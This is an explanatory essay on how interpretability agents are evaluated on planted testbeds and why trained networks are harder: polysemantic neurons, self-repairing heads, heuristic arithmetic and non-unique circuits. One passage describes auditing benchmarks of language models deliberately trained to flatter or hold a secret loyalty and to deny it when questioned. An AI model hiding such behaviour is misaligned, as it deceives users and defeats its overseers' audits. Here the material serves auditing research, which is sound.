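# Why agent success on planted testbeds may not predict success on real networks

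## Planted tests for interpretability agents and the inference drawn from them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by working out what its internal parts do. The work is slow because a researcher has to pick a part, guess what it does, test the guess with an experiment, and revise it if the results don't fit. Large networks have far more parts than people can study this way, so several groups have given the work to interpretability agents, which are language models that choose and run experiments on another network and then write an explanation of what they found.

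Researchers often test interpretability agents on planted testbeds, which are problems whose answers the researchers built in. They write a function, train a known mechanism into a small network, or teach a language model a hidden behavior, then check whether the agent's explanation matches the known one, called the ground truth. The agents are meant for networks in which nobody planted anything, so predicting their success there from a planted test requires an inference.

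### Neurons, heads, features and circuits

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. The input enters as a list of numbers, each layer combines the numbers it receives using stored values called weights, and the last layer's numbers are the output. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that developers only need to design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

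Activations are the numbers that an input produces inside a network. A neuron, the network's smallest unit, takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, applies a simple function to the sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and outputs a single number. If that number is high for pictures of dogs and low for everything else, researchers say the neuron responds to dogs.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks that read text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from one token's list to another's. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the pair of weight matrices that determines which positions in the text a head draws from, from the pair that determines what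 it writes at the position where it is working.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. A well-known example in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its attention heads detect that one name occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the circuit's size as 26 heads.

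Sparse autoencoder features need a little more explanation. A concept may correspond to a pattern across many neurons and not to any one of them, and a sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that searches for such patterns. Write $x$ for the list of activations at one place in the model. The autoencoder learns a long catalogue of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots, d_n$, usually many more than $x$ has entries, and rebuilds $x$ as

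$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero for nearly all $i$ on any given input. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalises the use of many directions at once. Each direction, with its strength, is a feature, and researchers then try to say what it stands for much as they would with a neuron. The word "component" covers neurons, heads and features alike.

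Sharkey and colleagues divide explaining a network's components into three steps: cutting the network into components, describing each component's role, and validating the description. The description can cover what activates the component or what its activation causes downstream, and preferably covers both. Validation tests whether the description makes good predictions, including predictions about the effects of switching the component off.

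Explanations also differ in strength. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) traces a shift in the field's questions, from whether a network encodes some property, to whether a component causes some behaviour, to which algorithm links input and output. These questions are easy to confuse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task never called for, so finding information in a component does not establish that the network uses it. A component may also affect the output in several different ways, which an on-off test cannot distinguish.

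### How an agent works through one component

Suppose an agent can submit words to a language model and read a single neuron's response on a scale from 0 to 1. The exchange below is invented.

| Round | Words submitted and responses | Descriptions still in play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | river 0.01, Tuesday 0.00, violin 0.02, knife 0.96 | kitchen tools; weapons; tools for cutting |
| 2 | pan 0.01, pistol 0.03, razor 0.94, saw 0.90 | tools for cutting; sharp things |
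| 3 | needle 0.04, scissors 0.97, ice skate 0.77 | objects with a blade |

In the first round, the agent searches without a guess to test. In the second, it picks words on which its three guesses disagree, such as "pan", a kitchen tool that does not cut, and "pistol", a weapon that does not cut. In the third, it tests the remaining guesses with "needle", which is sharp but has no blade, and "ice skate", which has a blade but is not used for cutting. The agent then stops and submits its final description, "responds to words for objects that have a blade".

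Working systems follow the same cycle with better tools. In each iteration, Haklay and colleagues' agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that fit them, and requests the next experiments with a reason for each. It stops when it returns a final hypothesis without requesting another experiment, after an average of 4.5 iterations and 14.2 tool calls per component. HyVE, the agent of Khan and colleagues, uses each refuted hypothesis to inform its next attempt. After three failed attempts, it keeps its latest guess as a tentative answer and moves on.

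Besides submitting inputs, both agents can look at which words an attention head draws on and use activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another and measures how the model's answer changes. With the blade neuron, an agent could insert the value that "knife" produces while the model reads a sentence about a spoon. If the model's next words do not change, the neuron may respond to blades without having much effect.

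MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a similar agent, MAIA, investigating a neuron in an image network that responded most strongly to photographs of people in formal dress. MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties, generated and edited images to separate their effects, and found that adding a bow tie to a face raised the response. The same article reports that MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis or concluded too early from very little evidence. The tidiness of a final description is therefore weak evidence that it is true, and someone has to check it.

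### Why researchers plant the answers

Grading an agent's explanation is the hard part, because the correct explanation of a trained network isn't known in advance. If training produced the blade neuron, nobody can look up whether "objects that have a blade" is right. A convincing explanation may still be wrong, and Sharkey and colleagues list several interpretations that seemed convincing and later turned out to be false. Agents' answers are also hard to grade because, as Haklay and colleagues note, they are open-ended and can vary a good deal from one run to the next.

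Researchers can grade an agent by comparing its answer with what human experts have published about the same network. But experts have analysed few circuits in enough detail for this, and the agent's language model may have been trained on their papers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without letting it run any experiment, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. Planting the answer avoids both problems. Researchers can make as many test cases as they like and know the right explanation of each, and the agent has to find that explanation by experiment or by a good guess.

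Planted testbeds come in three kinds. In the simplest, researchers write functions by hand that behave like network components, such as one that returns a high number for words about a particular subject. The agent can call these functions but cannot see their code. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 such problems.

Other researchers train known circuits into small transformers. They compile a short program into a transformer whose layout is fully known, then train a more natural-looking transformer, constraining its parts to play the same roles. Khan and colleagues took 84 such circuits and used the programs to label what each of their 163 components does.

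Planted tests have also been extended to full-size language models. Researchers train a model to have a habit and to deny it when questioned, and the agent must discover the habit. The agent therefore has to explain the behaviour of a whole model rather than the role of one component. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 of these models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

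### From planted cases to trained networks

When an agent explains planted cases correctly, the inference that it will also explain trained networks correctly assumes that the planted cases resemble trained networks in the respects that matter. Schwettmann and colleagues state this assumption more openly than most. They modelled their functions on phenomena that others had observed in real networks, and they argue on that basis that the functions exercise "the kinds of interpretability behaviors that will be required" for understanding such networks. That claim depends on three conditions, and a testbed can meet one of them and fail another.

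For success on a planted test to predict success on a real network, both must require the same skill. An agent that submits words to a function and reads off numbers practises choosing informative inputs. Explaining an attention head also takes well-designed interventions, but their results are harder to interpret in a network whose parts interact. After researchers disable a head, later components can partly make up for the loss, as Hu and colleagues point out, so the measured effect mixes the head's own contribution with the response of everything downstream. An agent that is excellent at choosing words could still be poor at designing and interpreting these interventions.

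Khan and colleagues tested their agent on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. In this circuit, some attention heads act as backups for others, and some parts look important under one kind of measurement but have little causal effect. On the planted circuits, the agent wrote its highest-rated component descriptions when it ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring 0.59 out of 1 against 0.58 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the Llama circuit, human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct and one of Gemini's ten. Gemini often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it. Ten components from one circuit are weak evidence for a general failure rate, but they show that two models can score almost equally on planted circuits and very differently on a real one.

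The planted case must also contain no clue that real cases lack. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), scores on implanted behaviours carry over only if the training did not embed the behaviour in an unrealistically easy form. For example, in *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of models trained to accept false facts, asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact, because of quirks in the training documents.

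The instructions can also contain clues. The FIND prompt for word functions states that a value near 1 indicates association with a concept and that there may be more than one concept. Sheshadri and colleagues instruct their agent to identify the planted behaviour, so the agent knows there is one. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know whether there is anything to find. An agent that always reports something suspicious would not be penalised for doing so on a benchmark in which every model has a planted behaviour.

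Finally, success must mean the same thing on the testbed and on real networks. In AuditBench, the agent makes ten predictions, and the run succeeds if any one of them matches the implanted behaviour. Someone given ten such predictions about an ordinary model would still have to find out which, if any, were true. The definition can also change within a single project. According to MIT CSAIL, the MAIA evaluation compared descriptions of synthetic neurons with the known truth, but scored descriptions of real neurons by how well they predicted the neurons' behaviour on unseen data. Both measures are reasonable, but a high score on one does not imply a high score on the other.

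Whether the three conditions hold depends on how planted and trained components differ. Four differences seem most likely to matter, and the blade neuron can illustrate each. It might show polysemanticity, the response of one component to several unrelated things. For example, it might also respond to French surnames, which an agent that never tried a surname would not discover. Its responses might be noisy, high for "razor" in one sentence and middling in the next, in a way that no short description captures. The model's handling of blades might have a distributed implementation, spread over many neurons, heads and layers, so that this neuron contributes only a small part. And there might be no single correct description, because "objects that have a blade" and "objects that can slice skin" agree on almost every word, and if nobody wrote the neuron, there is no intended description to decide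 between them.

Hand-written functions can imitate some of the complications of real networks. FIND, for example, includes functions with added noise and functions that respond to two unrelated subjects. Distributed implementation is much harder to imitate in a function that the agent can only call from outside. Also, when the same person writes a function and its reference description, the function has a correct answer by design.

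## What neurons and circuits in trained networks look like

The blade neuron is invented, so it cannot show how often trained components have the complications it illustrates. Researchers have found polysemanticity, irregular responses and distributed implementation in trained networks. It is harder to determine by measurement whether a component has a single correct description. Most of the studies date from 2021 to 2024 and use networks that are small by 2026 standards. The studies are good evidence that the complications exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are in the largest models now in use.

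### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by running many inputs through the network and looking for what the few that activate it most have in common. This works well if most of the neuron's effect on the network's output comes from those inputs. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether it does in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of how far its predictions are from the correct labels) changed on each of 50,000 photographs. Then they ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the neuron and added up the changes from the top of the ranking down. The table gives averages over the network's neurons.

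| Photographs counted, from the strongest activation down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

If every photograph mattered equally, the top 15 would account for 0.03% of the effect. They account for almost nine times that, so strong activations do matter more than weak ones, but 15 photographs are too few to add up to much. The effect is more concentrated in the network's last group of layers, where the top 10% of photographs account for 39% of it, than in the first layer, where they account for 12%. The totals count the size of every change, whether removing the neuron hurt or helped the prediction, so part of the effect at low activations may be interference that the network would do better without. Even so, the figures cast some doubt on automatic methods such as MILAN and CLIP-Dissect,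 which describe a neuron from its top 15 and top 100 images respectively.

Weak activations are a bigger problem when a neuron responds to different things at different strengths. Neuron 140 in the last group of layers responds to birds at nearly every strength, although the type of bird changes. But neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing when its activation is high and to dogs and similar animals when it is lower, so a method that examines only the top images misses the dogs.

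Oikarinen and Weng's own method describes a neuron with a weighted list of up to ten concepts. The list for neuron 136 starts with snowmobile (weight 2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97). Since sleds are on the list, the dogs may be related to the snow after all. It is generally hard to count how many unrelated things a neuron responds to.

One way to measure how much a description leaves out is to use it to predict a neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng did this with their weighted lists of concepts, using images that had played no part in writing the lists. For ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, where 1 would be perfect. The best earlier method, which gives each neuron one description, reached 0.19. Across five image networks, the weighted lists averaged between 0.22 and 0.50. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the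 variation in a neuron's activation. Some of the shortfall may come from errors by the image model that judged which concepts each picture contained, but these neurons clearly do a good deal that ten concepts don't capture.

### A worked example

A description of a neuron can look right and still miss most of what the neuron does. For example, suppose researchers run 1,000 inputs through a network and record one neuron's activation on each.

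| Kind of input | Number of inputs | Activation on each | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| C | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Everything else | 850 | 0 | 0 |

The ten inputs with the highest activations are all of kind A, so anyone who looks at them will write "responds to A", but that description covers only 20% of the total activation (80 of 400 units).

Correlation over all 1,000 inputs is a stricter test. Let the description predict 1 for A inputs and 0 for the rest. The activations have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.114, the predictions have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.0995, and the product of activation and prediction averages 0.08. The correlation is then

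$$r = \frac{0.08 - 0.4 \times 0.01}{1.114 \times 0.0995} \approx 0.69$$

The description "A" has a correlation of 0.69, well above every average that Oikarinen and Weng measured, even though it leaves out 140 of the 150 inputs that activate the neuron. Correlation gives extra weight to extreme values, and the A inputs produce by far the most extreme activations. Changing the description to "A or B" raises the share of activation it covers from 20% to 50%, but raises the correlation only to 0.74. "A, B or C" covers all of the activation and reaches 0.86. To reach 1, the description also has to give the relative strengths, 8, 3 and 2.

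Many published evaluations would have missed the problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that most studies with human raters show raters only a neuron's top inputs and ask whether the description matches. This measures recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that the description fits, and "A" would score perfectly. It does not check weaker activations, or whether other inputs that fit the description activate the neuron at all. When Oikarinen and colleagues had raters judge descriptions across the whole range of inputs for two image models, the weighted lists did best, ahead of recent descriptions written by language models. Two of the researchers had invented the weighted lists, so an independent replication would be useful.

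Random sampling, by contrast, usually misses A. Ten random inputs to the example neuron would include an A input only about 10% of the time, and about 20% of the time none of the ten would activate the neuron. An agent therefore has to look at the top inputs to find A, then look lower down to find B and C. Top inputs also account for less of a neuron's behavior in ResNet-50 than in this example. The top 5% of inputs carry half of the example neuron's activation, while the top 10% of photographs carried less than a third of a ResNet-50 neuron's effect.

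### Patterns that hold on one dataset and fail on another

Looking at more of a neuron's range does not help if all the inputs come from the same source. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT, an early Google language model, and examined the 768 neurons its last layer uses to summarise a sentence. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages used in a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

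Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have written a clear and plausible description of the neuron that did not fit the other two.

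Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top ten or a random draw. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets, against 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The annotators differed widely, reporting from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set, so some of the patterns may reflect the annotator's judgment rather than the neuron's behavior.

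Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that nobody would expect to mean anything. Both annotators saw patterns in 82% of the sets of ten sentences that lay furthest out in these directions. The researchers propose that this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the top ten in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the top ten in a given direction differ between collections. A shared topic among a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron detects that topic.

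Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of the neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. That is still more than chance would produce, and they take it as evidence that some directions in BERT mean the same thing everywhere.

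None of this resembles the random noise that researchers can add to a planted function. A noisy function returns

$$y = g(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $g$ is the clean function and $\varepsilon$ is a random error. An agent can average the error away. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the agent tests 25 words for bladed objects, its average is off by only about 0.04. The correct description of $g$ also stays correct whatever text the agent tries.

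Neuron 221 gives the same activation for the same sentence every time, but the description that fits it changes with the kind of text. Testing another thousand Quora questions would make an agent surer that the neuron detects questions about songs. The agent would have to test novels or encyclopedia entries to learn otherwise, and the Quora results would give it no reason to. Success on noisy planted functions shows that an agent can handle random measurement error, which is much easier than discovering that a description fits only one kind of text.

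### Heads that take over from other heads

Individual components are hard to describe, and networks also spread a single job over many of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites 1986 discussions of this idea by Geoffrey Hinton. Hu and colleagues point out one form of the problem, in which later components make up for a disabled head.

The best-known case comes from the circuit that completes the Mary-and-John sentence in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the circuit, identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. To check that they had found them all, the researchers knocked out all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about unrelated people. The logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" minus its score for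 "John" before it turns scores into probabilities, fell by only 5%.

Eight other heads had taken over the job. Before the knockout, four of these "backup" heads behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The researchers explain why this matters with a thought experiment in which a network runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either one works. Someone who finds only one of them can reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly and still miss half of the mechanism.

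The circuit also contains two "negative" name movers, which lower the score of the correct name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Researchers now dispute the role that the study gave to one previous-token head. If the network exactly followed the steps that the study assigns to the heads, it would always give the right name, but GPT-2 small does so on about four in five prompts, 79.7% in the run reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

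The 2022 researchers guessed that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so the network learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they applied activation patching to a whole attention layer and tracked how every later layer responded.

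When an attention layer was removed, one later attention layer typically increased its contribution. Some later MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers) normally lower the score of the model's favoured answer, and they lowered it less after the removal. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

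*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the test to single heads and ordinary text, using several families of models up to Llama-7B. It started from a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next word. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the score by 0.5 if nothing else changed. If the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3.

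Many heads in the later layers showed this kind of repair, but it was partial and erratic. The amount of repair for one head could vary enormously from word to word, and some heads showed no clear relation between their direct effect and the result of removing them. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda traced roughly 30% of the effect to a rescaling step, though they offer that figure only as a rough indication. Before a model computes its scores, it divides its running list of numbers by a measure of the list's overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that measure, so the model divides by less and amplifies everything that remains. Individual neurons accounted for more of the repair, but the neurons involved differed from text to text. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined closely, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair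 on more than 16% of the words.

They also found that, on general text, some of the heads labeled "backup" on the Mary-and-John sentences move names even when no other head is missing. The label was right for one family of sentences, much as "song titles" was right for neuron 221 on Quora.

Repair of this kind can hide a head's importance from an agent. Rushing and Nanda think the damage is limited for researchers who only want to know which heads belong to a circuit, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. Explaining what a head does takes more evidence, and a small or erratic effect provides little. An agent could also name a backup head in GPT-2 small without looking for it, as GPT-5 did when Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit.

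### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Each group of heads in the Mary-and-John circuit has a job that can be described in one sentence. Mental arithmetic in language models is much less orderly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied it in four models, mainly Llama-3-8B, the model in which Khan and colleagues later tested their agent on a sum of three numbers. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts such as "226 - 68 =" for each of the four basic operations and kept the ones it answered correctly.

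Activation patching first identified the components that changed the answer. A few attention heads moved the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the MLP layers in the second half of the network computed the answer there. These parts alone reproduced 96% of the model's performance. In each of those MLP layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough. Each operation largely had its own neurons, and about 45% of the important ones served only one operation.

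Most of these neurons follow a crude rule. One of them activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others activate when one of the numbers in the problem is even or falls within some range. Many neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they add more to it than to any other number, though none of them computes 158 alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They used an automatic procedure to sort the important neurons into types of rule, counting a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. The procedure placed 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation in at least one type.

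To test whether the model relies on these rules, they switched off all the neurons of one type and retested it on problems to which that rule applied. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still solved most of the problems because other rules also pointed to the right number. When they instead switched off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to a particular problem, accuracy fell close to zero. They ran this second test on Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training, and got the same result at every stage they tested. So the model had not replaced the rules with a cleaner method later in training.

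Neurons also don't follow these rules exactly. For example, a neuron that responds to most problems with an even first number may fail to respond to 226. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected mistakes to come from problems with too few rules. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons added slightly less to the correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves, from patterns that people can recognise, so the 91% depends partly on their choice of categories.

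A correct and complete description of the neuron for results between 150 and 180, or of any other neuron in the bag, would reveal very little about how the model subtracts. Even thousands of these descriptions would give an agent only a long list of tendencies. When researchers compile a program into a network, correct descriptions of the parts together describe a single procedure, because each part has a role in it.

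### Sparse autoencoder features

An agent could explain sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, since these features are supposed to separate the concepts that neurons mix together. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes two complications with these features. In splitting, the autoencoder divides one concept among several features, so knives, razors and saws might each have a feature while blades in general have none. In absorption, a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, a general blade feature might stay at zero for "scalpel" because a surgery feature already carries that information. An agent testing the blade feature would see this exception and might wrongly conclude that the model had failed to register the blade.

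Switching features off is as unreliable as switching heads off. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a model may use a feature and yet perform just as well when a researcher removes it, because another pathway carries the same information. Interventions can also make an unused pathway look important. In a 2024 counterexample they discuss, researchers inserted a pattern with two parts. One reflected a concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Inserting both changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using, so the experiment gave the result an agent would have hoped for but supported a false explanation.

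An autoencoder's settings heavily affect how many of the right features it finds. The survey describes a synthetic experiment in which researchers generated the data from 128 known features. An autoencoder that could use 20 features per input recovered 98.4% of them, and one that could use 50 recovered 23.4%. The researchers could calculate these percentages only because they had made the features themselves.

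## Why a trained component may have no single correct description

In a trained network, where nobody designed the features, several explanations may be equally correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual standards of correctness in mechanistic interpretability provide identifiability, meaning that only one explanation meets a given standard. On networks small enough to check thoroughly, the standards almost never narrowed the possibilities to one explanation.

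### One network, two algorithms

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to describe it is "a or b, but not both", which checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another is "a without b, or b without a", which checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1. These are different algorithms because their intermediate steps differ, but they give the same output on all four possible inputs.

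A single network can fit both. In this invented one, a neuron computes $m = \max(0, a+b-1)$, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and two later neurons, $p$ and $q$, determine the output:

$$p = 2a + b - 2m, \qquad q = 1 + b - 2m, \qquad \text{output} = \frac{p + q - 1}{2}$$

To match $p$ and $q$ to the steps of an algorithm, a researcher has to decide how high an activation must be to count as "yes".

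| a | b | p | q | p above 0.5 | q above 0.5 | p above 1.5 | q above 1.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | yes | no | no | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | no | no | 0 |

With the line at 0.5, $p$ means "a or b", $q$ means "not both", and the output is 1 when both are "yes". With the line at 1.5, $p$ means "a without b", $q$ means "b without a", and the output is 1 when either is "yes". An agent could therefore describe $p$ as detecting "a or b" or "a without b". The activations fit both descriptions equally well, since each has a correlation of 0.82 with $p$ over the four inputs.

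An intervention can sometimes distinguish between two such descriptions, but the following one does not. Take the input where only b is 1, and change $q$'s activation from 2 to 1, the value it has when both inputs are 0. If the network computes "a or b, but not both", both steps are still "yes" and the output should stay at 1. If it computes "a without b, or b without a", both steps are now "no" and the output should fall to 0. The network returns 0.5, which supports neither description.

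### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues trained multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Their first example learned exclusive-or and had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was small enough that they could enumerate candidate explanations and test each one, which they did for two strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

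One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that made no errors, which they called perfect circuits. For each circuit, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate (a yes-or-no function such as "and" or "or") that fitted a neuron's activations, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding it. They treated two interpretations as the same if they differed only in swapping the labels "yes" and "no". The circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations each on average, or about 45,500 in total.

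A second exclusive-or network had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. The researchers publish all 24 interpretations of one small circuit, which show why the counts are so large. Some differ in where they put the dividing line, as with $p$. With the line at -0.003, one neuron separates "both inputs are 1" from the other three cases, and with the line at 0.321, the same neuron separates "both inputs are 0".

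Other interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. One neuron in the second layer receives "not both" from one neuron and "neither" from another. Its activations fit the gates "not both, or neither" and "not both" equally well. No input can distinguish the two gates, because they would disagree only if both network inputs were 1 and 0 at the same time. Much of the count of 114,230 may therefore reflect differences without much substance.

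The other strategy is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. To test for a match, researchers swap activations between two inputs, as with $q$ above, and make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. The match is perfect if the network and the algorithm give the same output after every swap. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for exclusive-or on their first network and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

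The swap test is much stricter than the logic-gate test, so far fewer interpretations pass it. In the main set of networks, an average of 2.7 algorithms per network passed the swap test, at about ten locations in total, compared with roughly 107,000 interpretations from the circuit-first strategy. For the second exclusive-or network, four of the 56 formulas tried passed.

Those four formulas are also similar. All start from "a or b" and "both", or the negations of these, and none uses "a without b". Two of the formulas are the other two with some intermediate values negated, and the longer pair repeats a check that the shorter pair makes once. For that network, the swap test did decide between the two descriptions of exclusive-or, and the remaining uncertainty was mostly about which neurons carried out the steps.

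Swapping activations between inputs cannot always determine which algorithm a network uses. For example, a network of on-off neurons could have a first layer with one neuron for "a or b", one for "not both" and one that copies a. A second layer uses these to compute "a without b" and "b without a", and the output is on if either of them is on. Swaps in the first layer always change the output as "a or b, but not both" predicts, and swaps in the second layer always change it as "a without b, or b without a" predicts. The network arguably carries out both algorithms in sequence, but an agent that examined only one layer would report only one of them, and every swap it tried there would confirm its report.

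### From a few neurons to language models

When Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no valid explanation, and the circuit-first medians are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the denser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

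Larger networks had more valid explanations, but training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number. It fell significantly as the researchers went from one logic gate to four, then levelled off. A language model is far larger than these networks and computes far more functions, so neither trend can be extrapolated to it with any confidence. The researchers acknowledge that the problem might disappear in large models, but think that anyone who expects this should demonstrate it. As a first step, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

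Two groups have since looked for different circuits that do the same task in real language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could complete the Mary-and-John sentences with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, yet each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies above 90%.

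These results use a lenient standard, under which a circuit only has to rank the right name above the wrong one. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared this standard with a stricter one that requires the circuit to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% under the lenient standard and 34% under the stricter one. As in the tiny networks, the stricter test narrowed the range of circuits that passed but still allowed more than one.

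Different sets of connections may also do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D" and later "A B C" the model should produce "D". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. The circuits had different connections, even when the researchers repeated an extraction with equally common words. But circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa, and in all but the smallest model a shared core reached at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

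The findings of Makou and colleagues are somewhat encouraging for descriptions written by an agent, because the choice of connections may be partly arbitrary while the computation they carry out is the same each time. However, the evidence comes mainly from one simple copying task, and Makou and colleagues did not look for differences in the features inside a component.

Whether the algorithm is unique also depends on how freely a researcher may translate activations into the algorithm's variables. Under fairly weak assumptions, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it solves by some translation. If the activations still contain the whole input, a complicated enough translation can recover the input and run the algorithm itself.

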